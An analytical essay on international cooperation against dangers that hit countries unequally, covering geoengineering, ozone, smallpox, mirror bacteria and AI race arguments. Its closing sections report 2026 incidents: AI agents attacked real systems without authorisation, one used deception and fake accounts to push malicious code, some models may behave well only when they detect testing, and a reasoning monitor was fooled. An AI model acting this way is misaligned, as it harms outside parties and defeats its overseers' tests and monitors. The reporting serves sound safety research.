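No country can solve climate change by cutting only its own emissions, but solar geoengineering, which reflects a little sunlight back into space, could let one country cool the planet by itself. In the most studied method, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it would form tiny droplets that stay in the air for about a year. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 did this naturally and cooled the world by about half a degree.

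Wake Smith, a former airline executive who now studies geoengineering, estimated in 2020 that offsetting one degree of warming by spraying reflective particles from aircraft would cost about $18 billion a year, which a dozen or more governments could afford. But the carbon dioxide would keep making the oceans more acidic, and rainfall might shift. If the flights suddenly stopped, the warming they had offset would return within a few years.

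When climate action is expensive, each country waits for the others to act, but if solar geoengineering is cheap, the country that wants the most cooling can set the temperature for everyone. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the "free-driver" problem. India, for example, might want much more cooling than Russia. A government that trusts its own scientists to manage geoengineering has a form of control belief, and as in the AI race models, a worse forecast could make it more eager to act alone.

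Many people fear that the prospect of a technical fix will weaken efforts to cut emissions. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, tested this with 104 participants in a version of the collective-risk game. Each group of four had 200 tokens in total, and each token contributed protected 1% of everyone's remaining tokens, up to full protection at 100. Some groups had a second stage, in which any one member could deploy a free technology on behalf of all four if the group had contributed fewer than 100 tokens. If the technology worked, everyone kept all their remaining tokens, and if it failed, everyone lost them all.

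| Chance that the technology works | Average group contribution | Groups that reached 100 | Players who chose to deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technology available | 78 | 8% | – |
| 90% | 65 | 8% | 80% |
| 50% | 93 | 36% | 15% |
| 30% | 92 | 33% | 3% |
| 10% | 95 | 39% | 7% |

A risky technology made people cooperate more, even though self-interested players should have contributed nothing when it was likely to work and the same as before when it wasn't. Only the 90% version seemed to reduce contributions, and that difference could be due to chance. Cherry and colleagues suggest that players contributed more because they were afraid someone in their group would use the technology.

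Players had reason to fear that someone in their group would deploy. When deployment had a 50% chance of success, only 15% of players chose it, but if four players decide independently at that rate, the chance that at least one deploys is about 48%. A typical group that narrowly missed the target would have kept most of its tokens if nobody had deployed, so those who did were taking a bad gamble with everyone's money.

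The result is encouraging, but the experimenters told every player the same odds. A government with a control belief might think the technology 90% safe while the others think it 10% safe. Judging by the players' choices, the confident government would probably use it. The others might respond as the frightened players did, cutting their emissions faster to remove its reason for using the technology, or they might decide that cuts were pointless. Every player also faced the same losses if the technology failed, whereas a government might choose a form of geoengineering that put most of the risk on other countries.

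### Is the main conflict inside countries?

Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that climate policy depends mainly on a domestic fight between those who would lose from it, such as coal companies and their workers, and those who would gain. They think most of this debate is wrong to start from free-riding. If free-riding were the main obstacle, they argue, governments would match each other's efforts and do little until a treaty stopped others from cheating. They find little evidence of either. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, for example, the EU went ahead with its own carbon market.

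The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Its exposure to climate change hardly changed in those ten years, but the party in power did. Republican and Democratic leaders disagree about how dangerous climate change is, so the government's beliefs about the country's exposure may have changed with each election. It is hard to tell how much that disagreement shapes their policies and how much they use it to justify them.

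Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, dispute Aklin and Mildenberger's case against free-riding as an explanation. In a simple model, a free-riding country cuts emissions until avoiding the next tonne would cost more than the harm that tonne does at home, whatever other countries do. The EU's decision to go ahead alone is therefore compatible with free-riding, as long as the EU did less than it would have done if it had counted the harm to everyone.

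Actual policies don't match that model, in which a country's exposure determines how far it cuts emissions. By the estimates of Ricke and colleagues, the United States should be willing to pay $48 a tonne to avoid damage to itself, but it has no national carbon price. Northern European countries should be willing to pay nothing, yet the price in the EU's carbon market has mostly been above €60 a tonne since 2022. Domestic politics could explain both mismatches. Northern European countries could also be acting on a belief that the damage will be much worse than estimated, or out of a sense of duty to other countries.

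Exposure also differs within a country. A Louisiana oil worker whose house floods has reasons both to support and to oppose climate policy, which a national average doesn't show. The domestic conflict that Aklin and Mildenberger describe is therefore partly about exposure, with some people fearing climate change and others fearing the policies meant to limit it. Those who fear the policies usually have the advantage, because a miner knows he will lose his job if the mine closes, while few people can identify the flood that closing it would prevent.

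Promises from abroad may affect this domestic conflict. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, by Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, reports three experiments in ten countries with high emissions. A foreign government's pledge increased public support for ambitious policy only if it was unconditional. An offer to act if others did had no such effect, although it would be the sensible offer in a trust game.

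Lower costs can change a country's position even if its exposure stays the same. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta expected draggers to accept stricter rules as clean technology became cheaper, and the cost of solar power fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023. While the pact was failing in Antalya, about 80 countries signed up to a goal of meeting 35% of consumers' energy use with electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief. A government can support that goal because it wants cheap power or has solar panels to sell, even if it expects climate change to do it little harm.

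## When have countries cooperated although their exposure differed?

Countries that expect little harm from a shared danger have sometimes accepted strict limits on its causes or paid to remove it. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although ozone loss threatens some populations much more than others. Rich countries that had already got rid of smallpox helped to eradicate it elsewhere. Since 2024 many scientists, including some who once hoped to build mirror bacteria, have argued that nobody should build them.

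### Why did every country join the Montreal Protocol?

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. When these gases reach the stratosphere, they release chlorine, which destroys ozone. According to an OECD paper, a given emission does the same damage to the layer wherever it comes from.

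The harm to people is much less even. The tropics lose little ozone, and ultraviolet light causes far more skin cancer in pale people than in dark-skinned people. Melanoma, which kills more people than any other skin cancer, is more than 20 times as common among white Americans as among black Americans. Australia therefore had much more to fear than India, though damage to eyes, crops and sea life was a concern everywhere.

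In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the treaty's value to the United States in 1985 dollars, counting effects up to 2165.

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| All members carry out the treaty | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The United States carries it out alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concludes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone. A forecast that runs for 177 years deserves little trust, but even if the Environmental Protection Agency had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, they would still have exceeded the costs of acting alone. The United States was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma. It had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978.

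Daniel Magraw, in a response to Sunstein, criticises cost-benefit analysis as unreliable and thinks that comparing ozone depletion with climate change plays down important differences between them. The cost-benefit figures also can't prove why officials acted. Some officials would have preferred that people protect themselves. In May 1987 newspapers reported that the US interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative to a treaty. Critics ridiculed the idea, partly because crops and animals can't wear hats or sunglasses.

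Business interests mattered too. Britain and France had large CFC producers and at first wanted weaker limits, although their people were about as vulnerable to skin cancer as Americans. The American company DuPont, the world's largest producer, could expect to sell substitutes for CFCs.

Ozone loss was a smaller threat to China and India, which also had more to lose from the treaty. They used few CFCs in 1987 but hoped to provide refrigerators for hundreds of millions of households, and the CFCs this required could have cancelled out much of what other countries cut. The treaty let developing countries delay their cuts for ten years, but China and India still stayed out.

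In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund that would pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals in poorer countries. It started with $160 million for three years, and the members promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion.

This was a bargain for the rich countries. By the Environmental Protection Agency's figures, other countries' cuts were worth about $2.2 trillion to the United States. Its share of the first $240 million was about a quarter, or roughly $60 million.

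The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later products that contained CFCs. They also stopped exporting CFCs to non-members. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), the economist Scott Barrett attributes the treaty's success partly to credible sanctions.

Such a ban hurts outsiders more as more countries join, because they lose more of their customers and suppliers. If only a few countries join, they cut themselves off from most of the world's market. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so its members were a large market from the start.

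The Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade with non-members was believable because members had their own reasons to carry it out. Without the restrictions, CFC factories could have moved to non-member countries and sold their products back to members. A 1996 study of these trade rules, published by Routledge, concludes that they contributed significantly to attracting signatories.

Barrett doubts that trade restrictions would work as well for climate change as they did for CFCs. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he warns that strong restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. CFCs were in a fairly short list of products, while almost everything that countries trade takes energy to make. A government that blocked all of that trade would badly hurt its own consumers, so a country threatened with this might reasonably expect the government to back down.

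### Why did countries without smallpox pay to eradicate it?

Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it. The United States had its last outbreak in 1949, but any traveller could bring the virus back, so the country kept vaccinating its children and checking arrivals. This cost about $150 million in 1968. The vaccine also killed several Americans a year.

Americans were at little risk from smallpox only because they kept paying for protection, and eradication would let them stop paying. The international campaign cost about $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979, or about $300 million in total. Foreign donors paid roughly $98 million of this, and the affected countries paid the rest. At 1968 prices, the United States alone would need only about eight months to save as much as all the foreign donors had spent.

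The Soviet Union had similar reasons to help. It had eliminated smallpox in the 1930s, but it had long borders with Asian countries where the disease was still common. When a traveller brought smallpox from India to Moscow around the start of 1960, the authorities vaccinated more than 6 million people. The Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, had proposed worldwide eradication to the WHO in 1958, and the Soviet Union later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine.

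Progress was slow until 1965, when the WHO set up a smallpox unit and the United States promised more money and technical help. According to a Center for Global Development case study, the United States was the campaign's largest donor. An American doctor, Donald Henderson, led the WHO programme. The superpowers worked together on smallpox throughout the Vietnam War, which Alexei Kosygin had called an obstacle to disarmament.

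But even the smallpox eradication campaign had trouble raising money. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007), Barrett puts the benefits to the world at more than 400 times the cost and argues that, in theory, free-riding should not have been a problem. If the virus survives anywhere, every country has to keep protecting itself, so none can enjoy the savings until the last country eliminates it. A donor that would save more than the campaign's total cost should also be willing to pay for it alone if necessary.

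In practice, donors were reluctant to fund smallpox eradication. *Smallpox and Global Governance*, which discusses Barrett's findings, attributes this to free-riding. It also quotes the campaign's official history, according to which success "was never a certainty". The campaign did succeed, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The sums were probably too small to get much attention from leaders, and each government could hope that another would cover them. So rich countries can be slow to pay even when they would clearly gain.

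The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to eradicate smallpox. But according to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, the Soviet Union also secretly developed the virus as a weapon. Unlike a natural epidemic, such a weapon might give one superpower an advantage over the other. Eradication made it more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating their people.

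The United States and Russia still hold the only two official stocks of the smallpox virus, in Atlanta and Siberia. WHO members have repeatedly put off a decision to destroy them. Both governments say they need the virus for research on vaccines and drugs. Each may also worry more about a hidden stock in the other country than about a leak from its own laboratory.

### Why have scientists turned against mirror bacteria?

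Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be a cell with these reversed. Nobody has made one, and RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimates that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

In December 2024, 38 scientists called for restraint. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024), they warned that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to recognise mirror bacteria, because immune defences depend on the shapes of molecules. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them. Some nutrients have no left or right form, so mirror bacteria could probably find enough food outside a laboratory. They might then spread through soil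 and water and repeatedly infect people, livestock and crops.

A rich country might hope to survive mirror bacteria better than others by stockpiling mirror antibiotics or developing resistant crops. Adamala and colleagues think these measures might give limited or local protection, but that nobody could use them widely enough to stop the bacteria from spreading and evolving in the wild. A country that kept its people alive for a while would still need farmland and a working ecosystem.

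A government's belief that its own laboratories could control mirror bacteria is also hard to justify, so it is a poor reason to make them first. A careful laboratory could make its bacteria dependent on a substance that doesn't exist in nature, but the bacteria might evolve a way around this, and other scientists could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Anyone who showed that mirror bacteria were possible would also show others how to make them.

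Countries also have little to gain from making mirror bacteria. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already produce them without the bacteria. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when governments began to discuss controlling them. Because the first country to make mirror bacteria would gain almost no advantage, a government that takes the danger seriously does better to hold back even if its rival doesn't.

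Some scientists gave something up by joining the warning. Two of the signatories write in Think Global Health that others in the group had spent years working towards the technology. Most of the group had at first doubted that the risk was serious. This is a rare case of people with a professional interest in a technology changing their minds after looking at evidence of danger.

According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), the chemist David Perrin thought the article exaggerated the danger and said too little about how the immune system and existing drugs might cope. He may be right, since nobody can test the question without taking the risk. But the benefits are so small that even a low chance of catastrophe is a good reason not to build mirror bacteria.

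Support for restraint has grown since the warning. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that a German government advisory committee backed the warning's main findings in 2025 and that several American funders have said they will not pay for work to create mirror life. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association have also jointly declared that mirror organisms "should never be created", according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026). That declaration came from an American and a Chinese organisation, not from the two governments.

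The U.S. government has since acted on its own. In July 2026 it banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that stopping privately funded work would require further legislation. The same policy bars federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", so the government did not need to trust its rivals before restricting its own funding.

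No treaty exists yet, and scientists disagree about how close research should come to creating mirror life. Adamala and colleagues would ban making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but would allow research on individual mirror molecules. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some scientists may want to protect their own research even if it would help someone build mirror bacteria. The Carnegie Endowment has convened an international working group, which is preparing recommendations on where to set the limits.

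This is the easiest of the three cases. In 2025, Cuéllar and colleagues knew of nobody trying to build mirror bacteria, so governments have mostly promised not to do something they weren't doing. The agreement would be harder to keep if someone found a profitable use for mirror bacteria that chemistry couldn't match.

### What would bring a less exposed country into an agreement?

A country with little to fear from a danger may still join an agreement that benefits it in other ways. The United States joined the smallpox campaign to save money on vaccination. By joining the Montreal Protocol, China and India got help paying for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals and kept their access to other countries' markets. The United States and the Soviet Union needed no such inducement to sign the ABM Treaty, because both were vulnerable to nuclear attack and both accepted the same limits on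 missile defenses.

Suppose an agreement would save one country $100 million and cost another $10 million. If the first country pays the second any amount between those two, both are better off. Unequal exposure blocks the agreement only if the exposed country can't pay, can't punish a refusal, and has nothing else the other country wants. Small islands are in this position in climate bargaining.

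A payment can secure cooperation even if the two countries never agree about the danger. India could want money for new refrigerator factories without accepting American estimates of skin cancer. Payment is useful when a government wrongly believes it is safe, because compensating it may be faster than changing its mind.

But payments also reward governments for pretending not to care. China and India got better terms by holding out, and a country more worried about ozone loss could have done the same. Trade penalties avoid this problem because they hurt a country equally whether it is indifferent or only says so. But they need a large group of members willing to enforce them, and they work poorly against a country that the members depend on for trade.

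The less exposed side is hardest to compensate when it hopes to gain power over its rival. The rival would have to offer something worth as much as that power, and might have to give up the security it was trying to protect. A government that thinks the danger is smaller in its own hands would also want compensation for the extra risk it believes it would run by standing aside.

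## Does the danger from powerful AI depend on who builds it?

People who want their own country or company to build powerful AI first usually argue that it would be safer in their hands than in a rival's. They may be only partly right, because powerful AI could do harm in several ways, and who builds it matters much more for some of them than for others.

### Who would suffer?

| Danger | Who would suffer | Does it matter who builds the AI? |
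|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Everyone, including the builder | Disputed |
| Misuse by criminals, terrorists or hostile states | Whoever they attack | Yes, because safeguards and security differ |
| War over the technology | Both rivals, and probably others | Not much, if each would fear the other's victory |
| Domination by the winner | The loser, and perhaps the winner's own citizens | Yes, a great deal |

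Loss of control threatens everyone because an AI system that escaped its developers would have no reason to spare their country. It wouldn't have to be hostile to do harm. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant. They add that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of their AI.

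Better control would not remove the other dangers. An AI system that does exactly what its user wants is more useful to a terrorist than one that doesn't. *Against racing to AGI* lists five ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their developers or users intend, would by itself remove only one of them. A single careful developer could not prevent another of the five, in which companies and governments each gradually hand over decisions to obedient AI systems to keep up with their competitors, until people no longer control much.

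Domination is the least equally shared of these dangers, but the winner's own citizens may face it too. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by a liberal, democratic United States would be better than one led by China or Russia. But they point out that whoever controlled the winning system, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. That would make a coup much easier. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to object.

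People can easily confuse the danger that a government will misuse powerful AI with the danger that it will lose control of it. If a dictatorship would use powerful AI to oppress people, that is a good reason to want a democracy to build it first, but it isn't evidence that the democracy is less likely to lose control of it.

### The case that the builder matters

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, argues that the chance of losing control of AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. The chance of misuse depends on their safeguards. "With the right choices," he writes of these risks, "we can make them very small." He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with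 a fixed chance of disaster.

This is a control belief, but Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety methods and match its practices to attract staff and customers. He does not conclude that Anthropic should simply rush to finish first. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He admits that this approach works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

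If the Race to the Top succeeds, developers will become more alike, and it will matter less which of them finishes first. The evidence for it is mostly Amodei's own account of his company. He knows Anthropic's precautions better than any outsider, but he has an obvious interest in believing they work.

Amodei wants the AI industry to slow down, but he thinks stopping development is neither possible nor desirable. One reason is that he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which is mainly a worry about domination. Another is that he believes AI can be built safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

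Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, makes a different argument, that a longer lead gives a country more time to make AI safe. He accepts that nobody yet knows how to control AI systems much smarter than people, but calls this "a solvable problem". In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, he suggests that developers might need to pause for six months at the critical stage, when AI systems are rapidly improving AI. A country with a two-year lead could pause and still be 18 months ahead. A country with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so it would probably not pause at all.

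Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty "fanciful" while the race is close. He argues that if a lead of a few months could be decisive, a government would gain too much by cheating. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, when each superpower kept thousands of warheads and neither could overwhelm the other by secretly building more. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

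Aschenbrenner's point about time is plausible, and close races are also the most dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But a two-year lead would give China as much time for safety work as it would give the United States, so his argument about safety favours a long lead, whoever has it. He prefers an American lead because he fears what a dictatorship would do with superintelligence.

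A lead also makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it. A government that is confident it can control its AI has the least reason to do so. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would sacrifice part of a lead, because the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment.

A country may be able to take some precautions without losing its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety measures on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". If so, even a country that is only just ahead can adopt ordinary testing and safeguards and stay ahead, though a six-month pause would set it back much more.

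### Why the builder might make no difference

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think that anyone who built superintelligence with today's methods would lose control of it. On the book's website, in *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, they compare AI researchers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl reactor. The operators had a well-understood machine and a safety manual, which they neglected. AI researchers have no such manual, and they can't learn by trial and error if the first serious error kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good intentions don't help, because an AI doesn't simply take on the preferences of the people closest to it.

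Yudkowsky and Soares are right that good intentions are no substitute for knowing how to control the system. But their conclusion depends on how hard that control is to achieve, which nobody knows. A Lawfare review of their book calls its central thesis unproven and names two other open questions: whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

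Who builds a powerful AI matters most if a careful developer could probably keep control of it but a careless one probably could not. Suppose the careless developer has a 60% chance of losing control and the careful one 10%. The choice between them changes the risk by 50 percentage points. If keeping control is easy, the figures might be 3% and 1%, and if it is nearly impossible, 99% and 95%. In both cases, replacing one developer with the other changes the risk by only a few points.

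These invented numbers illustrate why people who agree that some developers are more careful can still disagree about racing. In the earlier worked example, when a rival is racing, joining the race lowers the danger only if a developer's own risk is below about 64% of the rival's. At 99% and 95%, the careful developer would therefore make a catastrophe more likely by joining.

### Does a decisive victory require a dangerous race?

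Katzke and Futerman argue that whatever would make winning the AI race decisive would also make losing control of the AI more likely. They do not address how hard that control is.

An AI system would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it could beat today's armed forces, every other advanced AI system that exists by then, and any likely coalition of them. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have systems nearly as good. So a decisive advantage probably requires a very fast jump in ability, perhaps from AI systems improving themselves. A fast jump would leave developers little time to check whether their methods of control still work, or to invent new ones. If they lost control, a system that could defeat every other army could presumably defeat their own country's too.

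The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a decisive advantage needs a fast jump, since a country might pull ahead steadily over several years. Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology helped the American-led coalition destroy a large Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. *Against racing to AGI* also suggests that dominance might depend on the size of the lead, so that a country with "level 30" AI could dominate one with "level 15" but not one with level 29.

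Katzke and Futerman answer that rivals would see a slow defeat coming and would steal the technology or attack before it was too late. They add that gradual advances tend to spread across borders. This is reasonable, but a decisive victory through gradual advances is still possible, even if unlikely.

A developer that is moving fast may still be able to slow down. With a two-year lead, it could stop for tests between one generation of AI and the next, even if each generation was far better than the last. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore most convincing when the race is close. Aschenbrenner also thinks a close race would be disastrous, and disagrees with them mainly about whether the United States could get a comfortable lead.

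Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show that every builder is equally likely to lose control. A fast jump might raise a careful developer's risk from 1% to 5% and a careless one's from 5% to 25%. A government could accept this and still prefer to build the system itself. But if it expects a decisive victory, it can't reasonably use a risk estimate that assumes slow, steady progress.

Racing may also weaken AI safety research. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Tests that reveal a danger are also of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping. Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs advanced AI, both to study and to help with the work, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. *Against racing to AGI* grants that this may be true of technical research.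 It is much less true of passing laws or negotiating with China, which take time however good the AI is.

### Could a country keep its lead?

A country that built superintelligence first would still have to stop its rivals from stealing it or attacking the project. Katzke and Futerman think this leaves the United States with a dilemma. If China can spy on the project, it can keep up, but if it can't, it may attack the data centres before the United States becomes unbeatable.

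They see three ways to avoid a war, none of them attractive. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no need to race. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of that size would be visible from its power use, chip supplies and the movements of its researchers. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

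Rendall and colleagues are less sure that China would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Theft is a more immediate problem. *Against racing to AGI* reports that AI companies generally reach the second or third level on a five-level security scale, where the fifth level would stop the best-funded state hackers. Aschenbrenner also thought in 2024 that China could easily steal the key secrets unless American companies became far more secure. A developer's caution doesn't protect anyone from what a thief does with a stolen copy of its model.

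Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a series of payoff tables to show how these doubts affect the decision to race, warning that only the ranking of the numbers matters. Their first table is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone.

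Racing alone is then worth the same as mutual restraint. But against a rival that races, racing is still worth 1 and holding back 0, so a government that was at all unsure what its rival would do would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore also need to claim that a country can influence its rival. They argue that holding back makes the other side less likely to race, and that agreements or threats can make it less likely still.

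Aschenbrenner expected China to make an all-out effort once its leaders saw how fast AI was improving. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found little sign of this in what China says and does in public. That is only mildly reassuring, because a secret programme would look much the same from outside as no programme. Rendall and colleagues also warn that American talk of a race could provoke one.

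### What did the incidents of 2026 show?

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) from more than one developer broke rules in ways that affected real people and organisations. One case was a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward.

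Another case allows a rough comparison between developers. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a difficult cybersecurity exercise. It allowed them to use the internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against outsiders. In the worst run, an agent used deception to try to get harmful code accepted into a real software project. A human reviewer rejected it, and AISI found no resulting harm.

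| Model | Developer | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | Not named | 44 | 0 |

The figure of nine runs comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally likely to misbehave and every run were independent, a difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI also set up some exercises incorrectly, which led agents to think they could not succeed within the rules. The test is decent evidence that Mythos 5 behaved worse than the other models in this exercise, but much weaker evidence about the two companies.

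Models from the same company can behave very differently. In September, Anthropic published a study of other incidents, also during cybersecurity tests, in which four Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. All but Claude Opus 4.7 believed, or at least wrote, that they were in a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often. Mythos 5 mostly carried on when researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it worked out that it was on the real internet, but did not stop in most replays.

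Anthropic, whose chief executive makes the best-known case for careful building, also made the model that did worst in AISI's test. This counts against the idea that a developer's concern for safety is enough to make its models safe, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents and published what it found, so a company that searched less or didn't publish its findings would appear to have a better record.

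Anthropic's first account of its incidents was also too favourable. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were biased towards believing this and had been reckless. Its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Even a developer looking for problems in its own models can therefore underestimate them at first. But Anthropic published the correction, which outsiders could not have made without the transcripts.

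### Does better training help?

Anthropic reports that in a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The company also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a test it had not used for training, but it could not trace the original problem to a single cause.

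This supports Amodei's claim that developers' choices affect the risk, although 30% is still a lot. It is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real situations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they detect that they are being tested. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the replays make it look safer than it is. The replays could also make the newer models look more dangerous than they are. Those models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated, so they might be more careful in a real situation.

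AISI's researchers are wary of the excuse that a model attacked because it thought its targets were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking this. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. This suggests that the companies share at least part of the problem, perhaps because they train their models in broadly similar ways.

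Anthropic also admits that, before these incidents, its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules. It has since added such exercises, but thinks its tests probably still have other gaps. A developer that fixes the behaviour it has found might therefore still be surprised by another kind.

Developers control a model's safeguards as well as its training. Anthropic calculated that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The incidents happened partly because the testers had removed such filters and had mistakenly connected the models to the internet. A careful company can plausibly prevent many accidents of this kind. But one of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos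 5 incident because the monitor, like the model, would have accepted the argument that the model was in a simulation. Safeguards outside the model may become less reliable as models get better at producing convincing arguments.

### What would show that one developer is safer than another?

The most direct evidence would come from outsiders who ran the same tests on every developer's models, with the same safeguards and internet access. They would need roughly 760 independent runs of each model to reliably distinguish one that misbehaves 1% of the time from one that misbehaves 3% of the time. AISI had 43 runs of one model and 35 of another.

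Testers would also need to compare several generations of models. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 come from the same company and behaved very differently, so one good or bad model is not much evidence about its developer. If one company's models did better year after year, including in situations they had not been trained for, it would be reasonable to credit the company.

Good test results also have to predict how a model will behave in other settings. The earlier *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. That result was useful, but it could not have shown how a later model would behave in a hard cybersecurity exercise. One way to measure how well a developer understands its models would be to have it forecast their failures before outsiders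 test them. A developer whose forecasts were usually right would have a better claim to be in control than one whose models merely scored well.

Models can often tell when they are being tested, so researchers should also compare how they behave in real use, which requires permission to examine records of that use. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent research group, broad access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of its incidents. If only one company allows this, outsiders can check its account of itself, but they can't rank it against the others.

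A developer's willingness to stop matters as much as its skill. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. For each such decision, auditors could check what the company knew at the time, how much it gave up, and whether competitors with similar evidence went ahead. Delaying a valuable model because of a warning from the company's own safety staff would be better evidence of restraint than any published policy. Auditors should also check the company's security, since caution does little good if others can steal the model.

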